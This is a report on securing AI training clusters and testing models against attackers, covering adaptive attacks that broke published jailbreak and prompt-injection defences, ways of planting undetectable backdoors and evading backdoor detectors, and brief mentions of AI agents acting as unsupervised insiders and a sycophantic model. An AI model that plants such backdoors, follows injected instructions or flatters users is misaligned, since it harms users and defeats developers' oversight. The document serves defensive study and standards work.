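Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents among possible insiders, because an agent may have the same access as an employee and act without supervision. They also warn that hardware in the largest data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, which helps explain why training engineers suspect a breakdown before an attack when they see a bad result.

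The draft is more useful as a list of threats than as a set of instructions. For instance, recalculating a damaged step only works if somebody knows which step was damaged, and silent corruption triggers no alert. Guo and Tomlinson also recommend "zero trust", under which every user, device and program has to prove its identity continuously, even inside the network. PyTorch's distributed features have no such check, so a developer following this advice has to add it in another layer, such as the network equipment.

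NIST acknowledges that established standards, guidelines and best practices for AI data centres are lacking, and presents its draft as groundwork for them. The draft covers only the computing environment, and NIST leaves buildings, power, cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a related project.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, reaches a similar conclusion by starting with existing standards. It assesses how well widely used ones, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, fit a data centre where one company trains its own leading models. It finds that they work well for the systems they were designed for, but that none was designed for AI training.

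A conventional data centre uses firewalls and monitors to inspect network traffic where it enters and leaves, or between internal sections. In a training cluster, most of the traffic is between GPUs, at very high volume, and the connections have no natural place to inspect it. Monitoring tools that work in an office network may be too slow.

The Foundation also found that existing standards don't adequately cover the integrity of checkpoints or access to them. Each checkpoint is a complete, portable copy of the model, though engineers see it as a way to recover from a crash. An attacker can steal one, or alter it before the run resumes from it. There is also no agreed vocabulary for incidents such as checkpoint tampering or the poisoning of a training run, which makes it harder to plan a response.

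The other gaps concern physical security, suppliers of specialised hardware, and the management network that administrators use to control the machines. Someone who gets into that network can restart servers and change their firmware, so one break-in can spread across the cluster.

The Foundation recommends adapting existing standards instead of starting again. Developers could take the strictest set of controls in SP 800-53 and record which ones don't fit a training cluster and what they do instead. They should also protect checkpoint storage and the management network as strongly as their most sensitive systems. This seems more practical than waiting for a new standard. However, SP 800-53, like the SSDF, comes from conventional computing, and recording where its controls don't fit doesn't give developers a way to check a gradient.

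### Which defences cover which threats?

The available defences protect different parts of a run. The overheads in the table are rough estimates, because few researchers have measured them on large clusters.

| Defence | What it helps against | What it misses | Cost to performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated and encrypted links | Outsiders who read or change traffic | False values from an authorised machine | Some speed, which is why PyTorch's developers left it out |
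| Isolated network | Most outsiders | Insiders, and attackers who enter through a developer's computer | Little, though it takes work to maintain |
| Robust aggregation | Large errors from a minority of workers | Small, consistent bias, and poisoned data | High for Krum with many workers |
| Duplicate computation | Wrong results, whatever the cause | Steps that nobody repeats, and bad code or data that both copies use | About 1% for one spare group in 100, or double for everything |
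| Hashes and signatures on checkpoints | Changes to saved weights | Weights that were already wrong when saved | Delays for hashing, which grow with the size of the checkpoint |
| Confidential computing | Operators and intruders who try to read or alter a protected program | Faulty chips, physical attacks and bad data | Under 8% in Atlas's small tests, which did not attest the GPU's work |

Confidential computing means running a program in a trusted execution environment, as Atlas does. It can show that the right program ran, but a defective chip can still produce the wrong result.

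Duplicate computation can catch both faults and sabotage without anyone knowing the cause in advance. Unlike robust aggregation, it can also catch errors too small to stand out from normal variation. Its main weakness is that both copies normally use the same code and data. If the ByteDance intern had changed a shared training script, a spare group would have run the changed script too and produced the same result. Duplicate computation therefore also needs a check that both machines are running approved code.

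Encryption is most valuable where traffic leaves the building. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects data centres in different places with dedicated fibre-optic cables so they can train one model together. An attacker who can't enter either site might still reach the cable between them. Within a single hall, fewer attackers can reach the traffic, and there is far more of it to encrypt.

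Developers need to keep older checkpoints as well as hash them. Corruption can continue for a long time without affecting the loss, so the latest checkpoint may match its hash even though the model it contains is corrupted. A developer who keeps only the last few checkpoints may have no sound one to return to.

### Training with strangers' machines

All of this assumes that one organisation owns the machines or rents them from a company it knows. Some developers instead train models over the open internet, on computers owned by many people. The start-up Prime Intellect did so for INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion weights that it released in late 2024. Thirty contributors on three continents supplied the computing power, and machines could join and leave during the run.

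Ordinary connections are far too slow to exchange gradients after every step. Each site therefore trained its own copy of the model for about a hundred steps and then shared the total change in its weights, which the sites averaged. This greatly reduces traffic but makes cheating harder to detect, because an auditor would have to repeat about a hundred steps instead of one to check each contribution.

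A contributor also has physical control of the machine, can change any software on it, and may be anonymous. A firewall does not help because the possible attackers are participants, and encrypted links only prove which participant sent a false update. Krum was designed for this setting, but one person could register many machines and exceed its limit of one half on malicious machines.

Prime Intellect gave outside contributors a narrower task in training INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights that it released in 2025. Reinforcement learning trained the model on scored attempts at many problems. The contributors generated the attempts, while separate training nodes updated the weights. Contributors also had to send a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate calculations so that a checker could confirm that the attempt came from the right model.

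Checking takes much less computation in this arrangement. A language model writes an answer one token at a time, but a checker who already has the whole answer can process all its tokens at once. Software can also score answers to mathematics and programming problems, so a contributor gains little by sending bad ones. The method doesn't carry over to ordinary pretraining, where a contributor sends a change to billions of weights, which nobody can mark right or wrong.

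## Can a model be tested against attackers as software is tested for flaws?

The team behind the log-in library tested a stated rule, that tokens expire after thirty days. They didn't have to try every date, because they could see from the code that it treats all older tokens the same way. The company with the phishing filter has no such rule to test. It wants the filter to catch scams however a scammer words them, and the result for one e-mail may not hold for a slightly different one.

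A tester can't try every possible e-mail on a filter. If each of 100 words in a scam has one synonym, the scam has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. A robustness test therefore searches for a version that still works as a scam and gets past the filter. Fuzz testing is also a search, but it looks for crashes, which are easy to recognise whatever the input. To test a filter, someone has to know whether each e-mail the search produces is still a scam.

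If a search for attacks finds none, either the filter is good or the search was poor. Researchers have repeatedly judged a defence to be good because their search was too poor to find the attacks that would defeat it.

### What is robust accuracy?

Researchers worked out most of the definitions on images, because small changes to an image are easy to measure. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an altered input x′ that is close to the original x but that the model misclassifies. The tester chooses a limit, ε (epsilon), on how far x′ may be from x. A common limit for images is 8/255, so no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

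Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right however they are altered within the limit.

Random changes to an input rarely reveal how fragile a model is. Suppose a simple model scores an image by multiplying each of its 10,000 values by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. The tester can raise or lower each value by 0.03.

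- If she chooses at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by about √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.03.
- If she matches each change to the sign of its weight, they all push the same way, and the score moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3.

The image changes by the same amount in both cases, but choosing the changes deliberately has a hundred times the effect. In a real model, the tester uses a gradient to find which way to change each value. Unlike training, which changes the weights to lower the loss, this kind of attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. It does so in many small steps and pulls the image back whenever it exceeds the limit.

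An attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, so a measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true one.

Small changes are harder to define for text, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a scam can be completely rewritten without changing its meaning. The phishing company could allow any rewording that keeps the fraudulent request, but then a person or another model would have to judge whether each new version qualifies.

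### Training a model on attacks

The best-known way to train on adversarial samples, as the AI profile recommends, is adversarial training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes it as one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over w: the average of [ the maximum over δ of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

where w stands for the weights, x for a training example, y for its correct label, L for the loss and δ (delta) for a change within the limit. The inner problem is to find the most damaging version of each example. The outer problem is to find weights that do well even on those versions. In practice, the program attacks its own model at every training step and then trains on the results.

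If the program takes ten steps to find each damaging version, this method calculates about eleven times as many gradients as ordinary training. It also prepares the model only for the kind of change the inner problem allows. How well it does so depends on how well the attack solves that problem, so a model trained on weak attacks may not resist stronger ones.

### Why did so many defences fail a second test?

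Other defences seemed to offer robustness with less computation. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven worked mainly by making gradients useless to an attacker. For example, a defence might round every colour value before the image reaches the model. A tiny change to the image then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. Images that fool the model still exist, but the attack can't find them.

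Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to work without a useful gradient. They completely broke six of the seven defences and partly broke the other. Four of the defences had 0% accuracy under attack when tested on their own. Adversarial training did not rely on depriving attackers of a useful gradient, and in its basic form it kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object.

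Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that a test is too weak. One is that the attack fails even when it can change the image without limit. Such an attack could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so its failure means something is wrong with the attack. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the list doesn't cover every case and can't serve as a conclusive test.

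By 2020, nearly all new defences came with results against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence they target. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen such defences from leading conferences and got past all of them using existing techniques. The researchers who proposed the defences had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

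*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, an automatic test that runs four attacks, none of which needs tuning, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. If one attack fools the model on 40 of 100 images and another fools it on 10 of the remaining 60, the robust accuracy is at most 50%, whereas the first attack alone would have given 60%. One of the four uses only the model's outputs, so it still works when the gradient is useless.

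Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Using a version that needs slightly more computation, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in every case but one. For 13 models, the standard version gave a figure more than 10% below the reported one. These results don't contradict Tramèr and colleagues, because Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

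### How robust are the best image models?

AutoAttack became the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 RobustBench models published between 2018 and 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, but its robust accuracy was 75.28% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. The 98 models tested at that limit had an average robust accuracy of 53.44%.

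Robust models also make more mistakes on ordinary images. Bunzel compared each one with a conventionally trained model of the same or a similar design. The robust models' accuracy on ordinary images was on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower, depending on the dataset and the type of change allowed. About half the comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published figures for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average drop ranged from 4 to 14 points.

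For the phishing-filter company, a loss like this could mean a filter that is harder to fool with reworded scams but misses more of the ordinary ones or blocks more genuine e-mails. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of the attackers targeting its customers reword their scams.

### What happened when researchers re-tested language models?

Language models have two related security problems. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as an e-mail, so that the model follows them instead of the user's.

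In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve published defences against these attacks. For most of the defences, the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Human testers succeeded in every scenario they tried, although a fixed set of known attacks had succeeded in none of those scenarios.

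Nasr and colleagues think evaluation in this field is worse than it was for image models a decade earlier, because developers often test against a list of old attacks, which is like checking a virus scanner only against viruses it already recognises. But the 90% figure doesn't predict how often ordinary criminals would succeed, because the researchers gave themselves ample computing power. They wanted to know whether someone could break each defence, not how many resources that would take. They also chose different tests for different defences, so the figures don't show which is best.

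*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than non-adaptive ones against every type of defence tested. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups in which a model had to keep information secret. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

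That filter succeeded at a task that resembles a software test, because a program can compare an answer with a stored secret. Writing code that recognises every harmful answer would be much harder. Still, developers can often limit what the surrounding software allows a model to do. The company with the phishing filter could let it label e-mails but never send or delete them, so a scammer who fooled the model would gain less.

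*AutoDojo* (2026) gives some support to this approach. Some of the ten defences in its adaptive test provided protection, especially those that put limits on the whole system. But most developers of defences outside the model still test them on fixed sets of attacks, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) calls confidence in these defences premature.

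### Can anyone prove that no attack will work?

For some models, it is possible to prove that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, improved a method that can be applied to any image classifier:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ (sigma).
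2. Run the classifier on every noisy copy.
3. Return the most common answer.

A small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change many of the votes. If the most common answer has probability pA and the runner-up has probability pB, no change smaller than R can alter the result, where

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

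R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

In the worst case, a change of size 0.64, or 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, is just enough to reduce the winning answer's share of the votes from 90% to 50%.

The size of a change here is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, with colour values running from 0 to 1. An attacker limited to a distance of 0.64 could change one value by 163 steps out of 255, or 100 values by about 16 steps each. If the attacker spread the change evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, each could change by only 0.42 of a step. The guarantee is therefore much weaker than it sounds against attackers who alter the whole image slightly.

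Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives the share of images that their best model for each radius classified correctly with a guarantee.

| Radius R | Correct and guaranteed | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. The classifier also has to run many times for each image. Nobody can calculate pA and pB exactly for a large model, so the program estimates them from the votes, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen high probability.

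Each image needs its own certificate. The certificate shows that small changes won't alter the model's answer, not that the answer is right. It doesn't cover changes larger than R, or changes that people would consider minor but that alter many values, such as shifting the picture sideways. The 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* cites successful attacks on certified defences. An attacker can make changes that the certificate doesn't cover, so a successful attack doesn't have to disprove the mathematics.

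The method doesn't transfer directly to the phishing filter, because an e-mail consists of words and there is no obvious way to add a little normally distributed noise to a word.

### What does a clean test prove?

Suppose the phishing company picks 1,000 scams at random from those its customers received last month, and the filter catches them all. If the filter's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is

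(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

The chance of seeing no misses falls to 5% when the miss rate p is about 0.003, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the filter misses fewer than 0.3% of such scams. When no trial fails, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this upper limit. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need about three million trials without a failure.

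A rate of 0.3% would still be useful to a criminal. If he sent 1,000 scams like those in the test, he would have a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

The calculation also holds only for e-mails drawn the same way as the test e-mails. Next month's scams may be different, and an attacker who searches for weaknesses doesn't choose e-mails at random. Similarly, the 15,000 attacks without a leak don't prove a failure rate below 1 in 5,000, because each attack built on earlier ones and a more capable attacker might have tried something else.

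*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires another company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on a random sample of past applications. But the company may have built the model to approve any application with a certain tiny change, such as one in the last digits of the amount requested. The company could then sell this secret to applicants.

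Random tests are nearly useless against such a backdoor. If a trigger phrase appears in one of every ten million ordinary e-mails, a random sample of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it.

### Can a more careful test find a backdoor?

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors can withstand any practical test. They describe two kinds.

One kind of backdoor can be added to any model and responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature. A tester who can run the model but not look inside it would have to forge a signature to find even one input that triggers the backdoor.

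The other backdoor stays hidden even if the tester has the weights and the training data. The attacker trains the model honestly on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training uses. To tell this model from a clean one, the tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. However, the proof covers only certain simple models, including networks with a single hidden layer, so it doesn't show that someone could hide a backdoor this well in a large language model.

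Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party must accept the risk of a backdoor. Their result also limits what a robustness test can establish, because an attacker could supply a model that no tester can distinguish from a robust one, even though every input has an adversarial example.

Attackers who only poison training data have less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that a model learns entirely from the labels of poisoned examples. If those examples teach the model when to misbehave, a defender with as many labelled examples can train another model to recognise the same trigger. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this.

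However, the proof is about reconstructing a trigger rule from examples, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The phishing company might collect such examples after an attack, but it would have none beforehand.

#### Recent detectors

Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for a trigger without knowing it in advance. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models that had a fixed malicious output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Because only 13 clean models were tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, by the calculation above.

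The scanner lets a model write freely and relies on it to reproduce some of the poisoned text it memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote, only one had anything to do with the backdoor, so a scan of that size could easily have found none.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers in the weights alone, without running the model. The method found part of the trigger phrase for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. It found none of 16 when Khilar acted as an attacker who knew about the method, and the attacker's changes did not make the backdoor less effective. Defences for image models have also failed against attackers who knew about them, but here the same researcher ran both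 tests.

Another approach is to leave the backdoor in place and reject inputs that seem to trigger it. *LoRAScan* (2026) does this for models with adapters. It rejected 98.49% of 12,475 prompts with a trigger and accepted 96.59% of 12,475 clean ones. At that rate, a filter using it would wrongly reject about 34,000 of every million ordinary e-mails. A company would need another way to handle those messages, such as a second model from a different developer.

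All these detectors can provide useful evidence when they find something, but a negative result is much weaker evidence, especially if the attacker could have run the same detector on the model before releasing it.

### What should a release test record?

A score such as "98% robust" is almost meaningless without a description of the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies them by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. With these categories, the phishing company could state that it tested against outsiders who can send any e-mail and see whether it arrives but don't have the model's weights.

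Its record should also include:

- the version record described earlier, plus any filters around the model
- the changes the attacker was allowed to make, and how testers decided whether an altered e-mail still counted as a scam
- each attack and its settings, the number of attempts, and the time and computing power spent
- whether the testers knew how the defences worked and adapted their attacks to them
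- all results, including clean accuracy and the accuracy of a comparable model without the defence
- the attacks that nobody tried

The last item is easy to leave out, but readers need it to interpret a good result. The company should also keep the successful attacks, with restricted access, so that it can rerun them on later versions.

NIST's free testing software, Dioptra, can help with repeated testing. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes a modular design in which users can swap datasets, models, attacks and defences, so a team could change one and hold the others constant. NIST originally built Dioptra to measure attacks on image classifiers, according to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*, but users can adapt it to other kinds of model. Dioptra organises tests, but someone still has to design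 an attack that suits the defence.

### When should developers test again?

The log-in library's test results remain valid until someone changes the library or something it depends on, but a model's results can become outdated even if the model stays the same, because attackers improve. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that models became less resistant as the model attacking them became more capable. A developer should therefore repeat the search for new attacks regularly and whenever someone publishes a substantially better method.

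Changes to the model or its system prompt also need testing. A full adaptive test after every edit would be too slow for most companies. The phishing company could run its saved attacks after each change and reserve the full test for major releases. The saved attacks would show whether an old weakness had returned but wouldn't find new ones.

### Should a model have to reach a pass mark?

A pass mark makes it harder for managers to explain away a bad result when a release is due. If the company decides in advance not to release a phishing filter that misses more than 5% of reworded scams, a filter that misses 12% has failed. A customer could also put such a limit in a contract and ask an independent tester to check whether the filter meets it.

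The main objection is that the score depends on the attacker as well as the model. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke would have met almost any pass mark in their original tests. A company under pressure could pass by choosing weak attacks or training its model on the attacks in the test.

The acceptable rate also depends heavily on the use. Missing an advertisement does less harm than missing a message that persuades an accountant to transfer money. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level of acceptable risk for that reason. The UK's cyber security agency, the NCSC, likewise offers neither a grading system nor a checklist in its *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), and warns that nobody can guarantee complete security against adversaries.

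Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence can be bypassed, but a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A low score against a standard attack is therefore good evidence of a weak model, and a developer can reasonably stop a release because of it. A sensible compromise is to use standard attacks for this purpose and to follow a high score with a harder test, rather than treat it as proof that the model is secure.

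## How much of the gap do newer AI security standards and laws close?

A customer could more easily ask for evidence about the phishing filter if a recognised document set out what a supplier should provide. Governments and standards bodies have issued several such documents since NIST's AI profile of July 2024, but some are still drafts, and only one, the European Union's AI Act, is law.

Two of the drafts come from NIST. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST (2026) has also outlined the first of several "overlays". Each overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and explains how to apply them to AI.

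In Britain, the NCSC published its machine-learning principles in 2022, and the government added a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, later turned the code into a European Standard, EN 304 223.

The newest document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. US agencies now write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" under a September 2026 executive order, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

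In the table, "required" in a voluntary document applies only to organisations that claim to follow it. "In part" means a general measure would help but doesn't deal with the specific problem.

| Document and status | Data provenance | Model versioning | Distributed training | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megas and colleagues, Cyber AI Profile: preliminary draft | Recommended (GV.SC-01) | Recommended, as an inventory of models (ID.AM-02) | In part: map training data pipelines (ID.AM-03) | Recommended before adoption (GV.SC-06) |
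| NIST, overlay for predictive AI: outline | Listed without text (SR-04) | Recommended (CM-02, CM-04) | In part: separate identities for training pipelines (AC-06) | In part: threat modelling and quality metrics (SA-11(02), SA-15(01)) |
| NCSC, principles of 2022: voluntary | Recommended (2.2, 2.5) | Recommended (2.5) | In part: secure infrastructure (2.4) | Recommended for models that keep learning (4.2) |
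| UK code and EN 304 223: voluntary | Required (Principle 8) | Required (Principle 5) | In part: secure infrastructure (Principle 6) | In part: security testing required (Principle 9) |
| AI Act, high-risk systems: law, not yet applicable | Required (Article 10, Annex IV) | Required (Annex IV) | Absent | Measures required "where appropriate" (Article 15) |
| AI Act, general-purpose models: law, applicable | Required (Article 53) | Recommended in the code of practice | In part: secure infrastructure, most capable models only (Article 55) | Required for the most capable models (Article 55) |
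| NIST, NSA and CISA, incident practices: voluntary | Absent | Recommended (practices 5 and 7) | Absent | In part: test the controls around a model (1.9) |

The column on distributed training is the weakest. None of its clauses covers whether the gradients passing between processors are correct, although general advice on networks and access would help keep intruders out of a training cluster. NIST's draft on AI data centres comes closer because it treats silent data corruption as a threat.

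### NIST's unfinished guidance

Megas and colleagues wrote the Cyber AI Profile for any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI. They conclude that standard cybersecurity practices apply to many supply-chain tasks, but they want organisations to give the origin of data as much weight as the origin of software and hardware. They also count the inputs that a finished model receives as part of its supply chain.

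For example, some organisations detect intruders with a model that keeps learning from daily network activity. An attacker finds out what sets off the alarm and does it repeatedly without causing damage. Over time, the model may learn to treat this behaviour as a false alarm and stop reporting it. Megas and colleagues, who give this example, suggest either not letting such a model learn while in use or checking the new data first. The phishing company would face the same choice if its filter learned from customers who marked messages as safe.

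The most useful clause for a buyer is GV.SC-06, under which the buyer should make sure, before entering a contract, that the supplier's training methods and input data are accessible and transparent. This is stronger than the SSDF's AI profile, which only suggests that developers consider telling customers where training data came from. But the developer of the general language model could refuse, and a small customer would have little leverage.

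Adversarial testing appears in the same clause, but only in the column on AI for cyber defence, which covers systems such as phishing filters. For other AI systems, the corresponding advice is to consider the supplier's trustworthiness, data, and training and evaluation methods.

The published profile is a preliminary draft, which comes before NIST's first formal public draft. NIST accepted comments on it until the end of January 2026 and held three working sessions that spring. It was still reviewing the comments in November, according to the project's web page, *Cyber AI Profile*.

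The overlays are meant to be more practical. The January 2026 outline covers predictive AI and uses two examples, forecasting when machines need maintenance and screening job applicants. It contains draft text for 11 controls and lists another 48 that NIST might include.

Two of the 11 deal with versions. Under CM-02, an organisation would record its machine-learning libraries, model architectures, data pipelines and model settings alongside its ordinary systems. Under CM-04, it would analyse how each change affects the model, because even a minor change can significantly alter its behaviour. These two controls cover much of the version record described earlier, though the draft text doesn't mention hashing the weights. Provenance (SR-04) and the integrity of software and information (SI-07) are among the 48 controls without text.

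Under SA-15(01) in the outline, organisations also set quality metrics, which can include a model's resistance to known types of attack, and don't deploy a model that fails them. Each organisation chooses its own metrics, so a company can pass by choosing attacks that are easy to resist.

For the control on preventing data theft (SC-07(10)), NIST's outline assumes that a leak may do less harm during development and training than after deployment. That may hold for a small model, such as one that predicts when a pump will fail, but it suits a leading language model less well because its checkpoints are worth stealing long before release.

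NIST plans a separate volume for AI developers, which would probably be more relevant to training clusters. It intended to publish the first drafts by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. After an update in October, NIST still listed the January outline as the latest document. NIST (2025) also said that a table linking SP 800-53 to the tasks in the SSDF's AI profile would be useful to developers but would depend on resources.

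### Guidance from Britain and standards bodies

The NCSC kept its 2022 principles general because many defences against attacks on machine learning were imperfect or untested outside research. It derived them by examining a typical machine-learning project from an attacker's point of view. The principles call for documenting how people create, operate and manage models and datasets, and for tracking and testing models that keep learning while in use.

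The NCSC's 2022 guidance doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because developers carry it out differently. That omission was modest in 2022 but is serious now. For example, a version of GPT-4o became sycophantic partly because OpenAI changed the reward signals used in reinforcement learning.

The UK code is more specific. Its 13 principles separate what developers "shall" do from what they "should" do. Developers shall track and version-control their models and datasets, and publish hashes of any model components they release. If they train on public data, they shall document where it came from and how they obtained it, because a developer will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

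EN 304 223 keeps the 13 principles, and its "shall" clauses give customers definite requirements to put in a contract. The phishing company could require the general model's developer to conform to the standard and then ask for the hashes and the record of public data, but these would not show that the data was safe to train on.

ISO/IEC 27090 is international guidance on security threats to AI systems. It can help an organisation choose its defences, but it doesn't set requirements that a supplier must meet.

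### What does the AI Act require?

The AI Act's most detailed security duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those used for hiring and credit scoring. A phishing filter is unlikely to be high-risk, and the bank's fraud detector from an earlier example would not be, because the Act excludes fraud detection from its credit-scoring category. A model that decides whether people get loans is high-risk, so the bank that hires another company to train one is a better example here.

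Article 10 requires the company that supplies the model to have suitable data management practices, covering how it collected the data, where the data came from, and how people labelled and cleaned it. The datasets must also be free of errors "to the best extent possible". Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the provenance of the training data and how the system's version relates to earlier ones. This is an advance on guidance that developers can ignore, but the Act doesn't specify a hash, a signature or a format for either record.

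Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph names several attacks that the company must address "where appropriate":

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, meaning attacks on pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples
- attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model

The company has to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these attacks. Because the requirement mentions pre-trained components, it also covers models that the company didn't train itself. If the loan model began as someone else's model, the company can't limit its security work to its own data.

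The Act does not specify how much evidence is enough. For data poisoning, the company could reasonably offer a signed record of each source and processing step, the results of its label checks, and a log of who changed the data. For a pre-trained component, it could show the hash and signature of the exact model it started from and whatever the original developer disclosed. For adversarial examples, it could report the results when testers who knew the defences looked for small changes to an application that would turn a refusal into an approval.

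An assessor could use this evidence to identify careless work, but not to rule out the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described. If "prevent" meant making every attack impossible, nobody could comply, so the assessor will have to judge whether the measures were reasonable.

Article 15 also fits some faults better than others. A labeller's honest mistake falls under Article 10 instead, because the labeller isn't an attacker. A faulty chip that corrupts training is harder to place, because Article 15(4) calls for resilience to errors and faults within the system or the environment where it operates, but doesn't mention the machines that trained the model.

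For credit scoring, the company checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor. It can also rely on harmonised standards, which the European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write. If the EU has officially published a standard's reference, a company that follows that standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. EN 304 223 came out of a separate process, so following it doesn't give the company this presumption.

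None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

#### General-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models, including large language models, have applied since August 2025. Under Article 53, developers must document a model's training data, including its type and provenance, and publish a summary of it. They must also give information to companies that build on the model. That information could help the company with the phishing filter, even though its filter isn't high-risk. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation but must still publish the summary.

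A summary of sources is still much less detailed than a list of documents with hashes. The phishing company might learn from it that the general model was trained on web pages collected up to a certain month, but not whether a particular poisoned page was among them.

Article 55 adds duties for developers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies partly by how much computation was used to train them. These developers must carry out adversarial testing and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The testing is meant to find serious risks to society, so a developer could meet the requirement without measuring how often a reworded scam gets past a filter.

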